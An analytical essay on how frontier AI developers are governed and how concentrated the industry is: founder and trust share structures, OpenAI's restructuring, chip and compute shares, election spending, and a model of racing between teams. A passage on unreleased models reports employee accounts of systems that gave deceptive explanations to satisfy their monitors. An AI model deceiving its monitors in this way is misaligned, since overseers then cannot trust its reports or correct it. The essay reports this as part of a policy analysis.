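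The critic's worry was reasonable, though later evidence made it somewhat less serious. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the company's charter required a special voting threshold for changes to the trust, and treats the absence of anything worse as mildly reassuring. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. But the trust also operates under a separate agreement that Anthropic has not published, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

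The new share classes seem to have given this power to different people. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. An engineer who joined in 2022 and pledged half of a large stake would have far more votes than a colleague who joined last month. This probably favours people who care about the mission. It also favours people who have worked with the founders for years and may find it hard to side with four outsiders against them.

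If Zvi is right, Anthropic's trust can restrain the founders only while a good number of employees support it or at least stay neutral. Those employees would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023 when they overturned their board's decision to dismiss Altman.

Changing the mission itself is harder for any one group. Under the usual Delaware rule, a board has to propose a change to the company's charter, and a majority of the voting power has to approve it. Unless Anthropic's charter requires more, the founders and the trust's directors would need each other's support to change the mission, but together they could do it even if every other shareholder objected.

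### When the founders leave

The founders keep control, and the Class F share keeps its full 50.1%, until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If four of the seven left, any two of the remaining three could control the share. Two of the seven are brother and sister, so a single family could gain that control.

Once the Class F share is gone, the employees' Class E shares expire too. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the trustees would become the most powerful people in the structure.

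Someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission could conceivably get hold of the trust's share. Anthropic answers that directors would still have to follow the rules about its public benefit purpose. But whoever held the share could choose most of the directors, and the directors would have a lot of discretion over what that purpose required.

### OpenAI's charter and its capped profits

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Courts can normally enforce a fiduciary duty. But the charter is a statement of principles, not OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so it would be hard to sue the company for breaching it.

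OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI has the same weakness, because OpenAI decides whether a competitor is "value-aligned" and how close it is. If Anthropic announced that it was 18 months from AGI, OpenAI could dispute the date, question Anthropic's values, or say that it was closer itself. To bind OpenAI, the promise would need to name an outside judge.

In 2019 OpenAI created a stronger legal structure, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, with a limit on how much investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment grew to be worth $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely successful. It was designed for that case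 because the founders thought AGI might produce more wealth than any company ever had.

OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company, so the board could legally dismiss Altman in 2023 over the objections of investors who had put in billions.

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These officials can go to court to protect a charity's assets, because those assets exist for a public purpose. No outsider has that kind of power over Anthropic's trust.

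OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, and will receive more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, so in the $10 million example, the foundation would no longer get the extra $4 billion from that investor, only whatever its own shares were worth.

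The attorneys general did not block the deal, but they obtained several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's other rules would permit it.
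- Within a year, the foundation needs at least two directors, including the head of that committee, who don't also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

The OpenAI committee's veto is stronger than any power Anthropic has given its trust. In the nerve agent example, the committee could order OpenAI on Monday afternoon to wait.

The weakness is in the last condition. When the restructuring took effect, almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, including Altman. People who approve a launch as directors of the company are unlikely to condemn it as directors of the foundation. Two independent directors are an improvement, but they can't outvote the rest. In July 2026, after the restructuring, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override internal safety advisers. The company still had until October to meet the condition about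 separate directors.

A stock-market listing could change OpenAI's structure again, for example by giving Altman or someone else founder shares. Before Anthropic published a prospectus with five classes of stock, PitchBook (2026) described Anthropic's structure as simpler than OpenAI's because Anthropic is a single company.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

After selling DeepMind to Google, its founders tried to limit Google's power over it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff so in April 2021. The Journal also reported that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

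This request is some of the better evidence about Hassabis's motives, since he was asking for limits on his own employer and had little to gain from publicity about a private negotiation. The founders would also have gained more freedom, however. They had almost nothing to bargain with, because Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made a separation even less likely.

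Founders who want to bind a future owner have to do it before they need that owner's money. Anthropic's founders avoided the mistake of waiting too long by setting up their trust while they still controlled the company.

### Founder votes at Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta

Google's parent, Alphabet, also has founder shares, but Hassabis doesn't hold the voting power they carry. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B stock, which has ten votes a share, and together they have just over half of all the votes. Neither runs the company day to day, but if they agree, they can replace the board that employs Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who is Hassabis's boss. The public debates whether it can trust Hassabis, but it hardly ever hears about AGI from Page and Brin, who could legally have the final say at Google.

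Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, so he can win a shareholder vote without anyone else's support. When he warned in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, no other shareholder could have forced the company to keep releasing its best models.

Musk also has special voting shares at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Before the merger with xAI, SpaceX reported in filings to the US communications regulator that he held more than three-quarters of the votes. The merger and the June 2026 listing will have changed the figure, though he very probably still has a majority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to share power among seven people.

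xAI also shows how easily a company can give up a public purpose when one person controls it. Musk set it up in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like Anthropic's. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. By then, Musk had already sued OpenAI for betraying its mission.

The table compares who has the final word at each of the five developers. It leaves out governments, which can overrule all of them.

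| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can change the mission | Who can veto a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors | The board and the founders together, under the usual Delaware rule | Executives and the board; the trust has no direct veto |
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | The company's board and the foundation, under the attorneys general's eye | Executives, the board and the foundation's safety and security committee |
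| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board, which Page and Brin can replace | Alphabet, since DeepMind has no binding mission of its own | Google's executives |
| xAI | SpaceX's board formally, and in practice probably only Musk | Musk | Musk |
| Meta | The board formally, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |

Musk and Zuckerberg each run a company from which no one can realistically remove them. Amodei and Altman each answer to a body that could remove them, at least formally. Hassabis is the only one of the five who reports to a higher executive.

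### Does founder control protect safety?

The best argument for founder control is that investors can't vote to force a dangerous release. Suppose a fund bought a large stake in Anthropic and campaigned for it to sell a model the company had held back as too risky. At an ordinary company, the fund could try to replace the directors or support a takeover by someone less careful. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure makes it harder to remove directors or push through an unwanted merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

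On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Founder control makes this promise easier to keep, but it also means that ordinary shareholders can't punish him for breaking it.

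Anthropic also faces business pressure from its spending commitments and its competitors. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. With its cash and the money from the listing, it could pay the first year's bills about three times over, so Amodei has some reason to say that going public strengthened its position. To make the later payments, the company must keep selling a great deal of AI. No class of share protects it from those bills, or from customers who prefer a faster competitor. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Kaplan blamed competition and didn't mention shareholders.

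Founder control also protects whatever the founders want, including goals unrelated to safety. Musk and Zuckerberg are about as well protected from shareholders as anyone in the industry, and their companies had the worst overall grades of these five in the July 2026 Safety Index. This shows that founder control doesn't guarantee care, though five companies are far too few to show that it causes carelessness.

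Investors can sometimes be the more careful party. The Straits Times points out that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise them at its annual meetings. Those shareholders might have had more influence under an ordinary share structure, although many others may have cared mainly about profit.

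Lichtenberg cites research by finance professor Jay Ritter that gives investors a reason to accept founder control anyway. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This may be because founders with the best prospects can demand more control. Whatever the cause, high returns don't show that founders are careful with risks that fall mostly on people who own no shares.

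Anthropic's structure is better than Musk's or Zuckerberg's on this point, because it requires at least four founders to agree and gives an outside body control of most board seats. It is uncertain how well either check works. The founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, so they are a stable group but perhaps not a very critical one. The record of outside guardians isn't encouraging. Fortune (2026), discussing a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard that compares AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had mission guardians who could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's has accused its owner, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism, and OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman within days.

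In both cases the guardians had formal rights, but someone else had the money or the staff. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wanted a firm date by which Musk would have to share power, and the terms of the Class F share include no such date. Anthropic could add one, publish the trust agreement, and give the trustees the power to delay a release, which OpenAI's foundation already has. None of these changes would give investors more control.

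## How concentrated AI development is: chips, money and leads

Even a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss needs high-end AI chips, and a small number of factories produce virtually all of them (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). A handful of suppliers make the fast memory these chips need and the machines that print their circuits. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, and he sees this bottleneck as an advantage because they would have few places to monitor.

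Data centres are somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures computing capacity by how many calculations chips can do per second. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 25%, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together had just over 5%. That excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, but Epoch doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap.

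OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use and own very few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing each of five frontier developers was using in December 2025, whoever owned it. The quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing draws. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products, so DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s.

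### Calculating an index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one giant and four small companies scores much higher than one with five equals.

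| Developer | Computing used, in H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But five equal companies would score 2,000, so a score of 2,219 mostly reflects how few companies are in the table, none of which dominates the others. If DeepMind's computing were at the top of Epoch's range, the score would rise only to about 2,450.

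The choice of market matters much more. OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five developers together probably used less than half. If they used exactly half and thousands of small users shared the rest, each developer's share would halve and the index would fall to about 555, which regulators would consider unconcentrated. The narrower market makes more sense for judging who might build AGI, because a shop that uses AI to recommend shoes isn't competing with OpenAI to build it. However, the table also leaves out Chinese developers and Safe Superintelligence, which are trying to compete.

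The index also treats every chip as equally useful for research, although a developer may have to use most of its chips to serve customers. And it treats the five as independent of one another, which they aren't.

### What it costs to compete

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest fleets of data centres, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta account for most of the spending. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch's forecast for the first quarter was within 1% of what the companies spent, though forecasting a whole year is harder.

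Much less money comes from selling the models. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that $72.4 billion of this was a change in the value of financial instruments. Most of the loss therefore came from Anthropic's rising value, not from cash spent. According to Zvi, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out over the same six months, and its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion.

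A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, so Anthropic's 2025 revenue figure of nearly $4.6 billion is fairly reliable. Half-year and quarterly figures are less certain because they are normally unaudited, and the company's market value is less certain still. Asianet Newsable calculated that Anthropic would be worth about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share. The shares sold for $83 but dipped below that price in early trading within a week.

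OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It filed confidentially to go public, but Altman then said the listing would not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). For its revenue and value, outsiders have to rely on leaks, funding rounds and the company's own statements, all unaudited. Epoch reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

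A newcomer would struggle to keep up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by August would have covered about two months of that spending. Revenue is also concentrated. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

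### Competitors that own and supply one another

Amazon and Google develop their own models and also own large stakes in Anthropic. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing, and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose to keep a cap on its ownership.

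Their shares carry no votes, but both companies have a lot to gain from Anthropic's success. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. If Amazon's own models lost customers to Claude, Amazon would recover some of the loss as a shareholder and some by renting Anthropic the computing power to serve those customers.

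| Investor or supplier | Developer | Stake | Main commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% | Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | Supplies chips and cloud computing, and sells access to Claude |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% at the October 2025 restructuring | Rents computing to OpenAI and sells access to its models |
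| SpaceX | Anthropic | None reported | Anthropic will spend up to $120.5 billion on computing into 2029 |

The SpaceX deal is the most surprising of these because Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use data centres that SpaceX originally built for xAI (IBTimes UK, *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, 2026). By October they had expanded the deal. According to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December. SpaceX said it had kept enough capacity for xAI's models, so it apparently still sees itself as competing in AI.

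Anthropic also needs Amazon and Google to reach customers. In 2025, 47% of its sales, or about $2.16 billion, went through their cloud platforms, and it paid them about 16 cents for every dollar of those sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Epoch, working from press reports about the fees, had estimated such sales at roughly $1 billion. The two figures may not cover the same sales, but the gap is a reason to be careful with outside estimates of these private arrangements.

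Counting companies can therefore overstate how independent they are. Suppose a hospital group uses Google's Gemini to summarise patient records and keeps Anthropic's Claude as a backup so that it doesn't depend on a single AI supplier. If it buys both through Google's cloud, it could lose both at once if that cloud failed or Google closed its account. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes more generally that several models may depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers can have a choice of products while a few companies control the infrastructure.

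Counting Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one company would raise the concentration index from 2,219 to about 3,220. This would overstate concentration, because Google can't vote on how Anthropic is run and Anthropic has other suppliers. The right number is somewhere in between and probably changes with circumstances. Google normally has good reason to treat Anthropic as a valued customer. But if chips became so scarce that Google couldn't supply both Anthropic and its own researchers, it would have to choose between them, subject to its contracts.

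Anthropic presents its partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a strength because they give it access to sales networks it could hardly build alone. It also warns investors that the partnerships could cause "conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". To reduce the risk, it has written software that spreads its work across chips from four makers. It has also begun leasing computing capacity under its Anthropic Direct plan, in which partners provide the property and power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. The plan should make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but Google and Amazon are among the companies that may help finance its infrastructure.

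### Spending on elections

AI companies and their leaders also spend money to influence the governments that could overrule them, and they don't all want the same thing. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It prefers a light set of national rules to separate state laws, and its main backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. By then, Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees, largely to elect state politicians friendly to the industry.

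These figures date from early in the campaign for the November 2026 elections, so the final totals will be higher. Although the sums are large for American politics, they are small for the AI industry. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on computing, so a year of Leading the Future's fundraising would have covered little more than one day of that spending.

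The opposing aims offer some protection against a single industry position. A legislator who supports mandatory testing can expect attacks funded by one group of AI investors and perhaps some help from another. But no comparably rich company backs people who want no frontier AI at all. Brockman's position is hard to interpret. In November he and Altman proposed common limits on superintelligence, while the network he had helped to fund opposed stricter state laws. These positions are consistent if he wants binding rules only at the national level.

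Barnett lists AI companies' influence among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He considers this influence reversible, but thinks governments would struggle to regain control once AI chips had spread beyond anyone's ability to track them. That seems right in principle, since voters can replace a legislature. Reversibility is less reassuring if companies use their influence to delay rules until problems that are harder to reverse have developed.

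### How often the lead changes

The lead in AI capabilities changes quickly, which is the best evidence that no single company controls the frontier. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many test results into one score for each model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In November 2026, the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

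Some of these changes probably mean little, because a small difference on a few tests can decide which of two almost equal models is ahead. Epoch adopted a new statistical method that month partly to better estimate this uncertainty. But even if a third of the changes were noise, no company would have stayed ahead for long.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for some abilities. On a separate index of cyber skills, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. If a company holds back a model because it could help hackers, anyone may be able to download something similar only about half a year later.

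A few companies can control most of the inputs while the lead keeps changing. For example, two developers might be the only ones that can afford to train frontier models. If each releases a model every four months, two months after the other, and every release is slightly better than the one before it, the lead changes six times a year, even though no other developer has entered and customers still have only two companies to choose from. Frequent lead changes are evidence that the companies at the frontier are competing with each other, but not that other companies can reach it.

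Companies also share inputs, which helps keep the race close. Google and SpaceX both rent computing to Anthropic, so owning the most chips doesn't guarantee the best model. Researchers change employers and take their ideas with them. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier even though Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing, which suggests clever methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

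These changes complicate the case for a careful leader. Amodei says the leading company has more influence over its competitors' standards. But a company that leads for only seven weeks has little time to use that influence, and customers who dislike its rules can soon get a similar model elsewhere. Altman's fear that a few companies will control superintelligence fits the evidence better, provided those companies remain largely the same while taking turns in the lead. This could change if AI begins to do most of the research and a small lead compounds.

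### Models that nobody outside the company can use

The index ranks models that outsiders can test, but a developer's best model may be unreleased. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies had unreleased models too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. They described systems that gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

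The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A middle option would be to offer a model's abilities through particular business, scientific or mathematical applications without full public access, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

Such a model has no customers, so it earns no revenue and adds nothing to its developer's market share. It can still give the company a great deal of power, for example by finding flaws in other companies' software, solving a scientific problem or helping to design the next model. Anthropic already uses most of its computing for work that customers never see. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went on training, research and internal use.

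Unreleased models also make the open-weight lag look shorter than it is. If a developer waits three months to release its best model, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the best existing model. If the developer never releases it, the public can't measure the gap.

The report relies on anonymous accounts from employees, who may be wrong about how dangerous the models are, and neither company has published test results that would settle the matter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called such fears a distraction, though he also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. The claim that the unreleased models are much more capable is easier to check. Axios reported that one of OpenAI's had helped produce proofs for hundreds of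 mathematical problems, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Other mathematicians can examine those proofs without access to the models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's point is good because a model can deceive its monitors before any customer has used it.

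A developer that withholds a dangerous model does what its critics have asked for, but also becomes the only organisation that can use the model. Releasing it would spread that power to everyone, including people who want to do harm. Either way, a few people inside the company decide, and outsiders may not know there was a decision to make. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Testimony would help, but regular reports to a regulator would be more useful. If developers had to report when each model finished training, what it could do and who was using it, someone outside the company would at least know how far ahead it was.

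## One developer or several: models of racing and of seized power

A developer's lead over its rivals may determine how careful it can be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. The model is a good test of the stewardship argument because every team wants to avoid a disaster as much as the others do, and the race can still end in one.

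### A race between two teams

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI turns out well. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

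A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − D, where s is the leader's level. That is also its chance of success, so undercutting is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. It therefore gains by undercutting whenever

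s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can afford safety of only D/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2, the follower's choices look like this:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Worth of undercutting | Worth of letting the leader win | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Gains nothing by undercutting |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Undercuts |
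| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Gains nothing by undercutting |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Undercuts |

If enmity falls from 1 to 0.4 while the lead and the teams' skill stay the same, the safety level the leader can maintain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would get from skipping every precaution. If complete precautions took a year, a lead of seven weeks, the median on Epoch AI's index, would be about 0.13. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could then maintain a safety level of about 0.27. Nobody knows how long complete precautions would take, so this only illustrates how little room for precautions a short lead might leave.

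### Why thinking a rival unfit is dangerous

The stewardship argument gives the head of each company a reason for high enmity toward the others. Musk and OpenAI's other founders feared that Hassabis could become a dictator, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states could win. In the model, the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety precautions, so a company in second place that thinks the leader unfit to hold AGI causes the leader to take fewer precautions, even if that judgment is right. Since the lead changes often, each company's opinion of the others eventually affects safety.

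Enmity covers only what a rival would do with an AI that works. A company may instead think its rival is careless, which is closer to the third step of the stewardship argument and has the same effect. Suppose the follower has no enmity but believes the leader's precautions are only half as effective as the leader claims. It then values the leader's win at only s/2 and undercuts whenever s is above 2D, as it would with an enmity of 0.5. A costly signal of care could therefore make a race safer by convincing competitors, even if the public never noticed it.

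The model's implications are also mixed on whether a careful company should ever drop out. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader who refuses to compete on safety, but their rules make the outcome easy to work out. If the leader, still ahead by 0.2, commits to safety of 0.8 whatever its rival does, a follower with an enmity of 1 can win with safety just under 0.6 and has no reason to go lower. The careful team loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 40%.

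If there is also a third team, 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other once the leader has stopped competing. The second team can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. This is the model's best support for Anthropic's claim that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused alone. The claim holds if the companies behind Anthropic are closer to each other than to Anthropic, and fails if there is only one serious pursuer. With several developers within months of the frontier, Anthropic may well be right, though this reasoning doesn't justify its being in front to begin with.

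### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, which means skill can matter up to twice as much as skipping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
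|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Of the three cases, the safest is always the one in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a little extra risk would win the race, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether the risk would make any difference. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

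Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The result about information complicates the case for more transparency, including public rankings of models. But it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not of their precautions, so companies could publish the results of their safety audits and tell only a regulator how far ahead they are. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach any agreement. They suggest reducing enmity between teams through shared technology, common aims and mergers, and favouring kinds of research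 where taking risks brings little advantage.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every team the same enmity, left out uncertainty about capabilities, and skipped from the start of the race to its equilibrium. Real developers also compete over many AI systems rather than one, so they can learn from smaller accidents before a large one. A commenter on the forum post *ai arms race* suggested adding a regulator, which the model lacks, and thought that teams might need some safety just to build a system that works in the real world.

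This last objection is serious because the whole race depends on precautions slowing a team down. Amodei's "race to the top" is a claim that some precautions make up for the lost speed by attracting staff and customers. If we assume in the model that a team regains half of the speed it loses to precautions, the limit on the leader's safety doubles from D/e to 2D/e, so a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 1 allows safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the team regained all of the lost speed, there would be no trade-off left. So even if Amodei is right about the race to the top, a small lead would still leave his company far from safe unless recruits and customers rewarded nearly all of its precautions.

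The model also treats a rival's success as bad only for the losing teams. It leaves out the public, and it can't represent a winner that avoids disaster and then takes power over everyone else.

### The case for merging efforts

If all the teams merged, the combined project would have no rivals and could take its time. Some proposals would merge the teams within one country. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

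Others propose sharing control among allies. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and MacAskill looked at Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and other countries built a global satellite network from 1964. The United States led the project, but other countries invested in it and had votes. A similar AGI project might make allies less worried about an American win, which would lower their enmity in the model. It would do little to reassure countries outside the alliance, presumably including China.

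*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research nonprofit Forethought, considers how having one project instead of several would affect racing, the concentration of power, and security against theft.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and governments could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. A merger would also end any race to the top of the kind Amodei describes.

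The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might speed up American development and increase the US lead. In the racing model, a larger lead lets the leader be safer, and Forethought argues that the United States could use the extra time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the models, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A single project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who created it to beat China might refuse to pause it when a pause was most needed.

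The effect on security is also mixed. A single project would leave thieves with fewer systems to attack, and the government could help defend those systems, but the project would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it might also employ more people and use more buildings than the separate companies had, giving spies more ways in.

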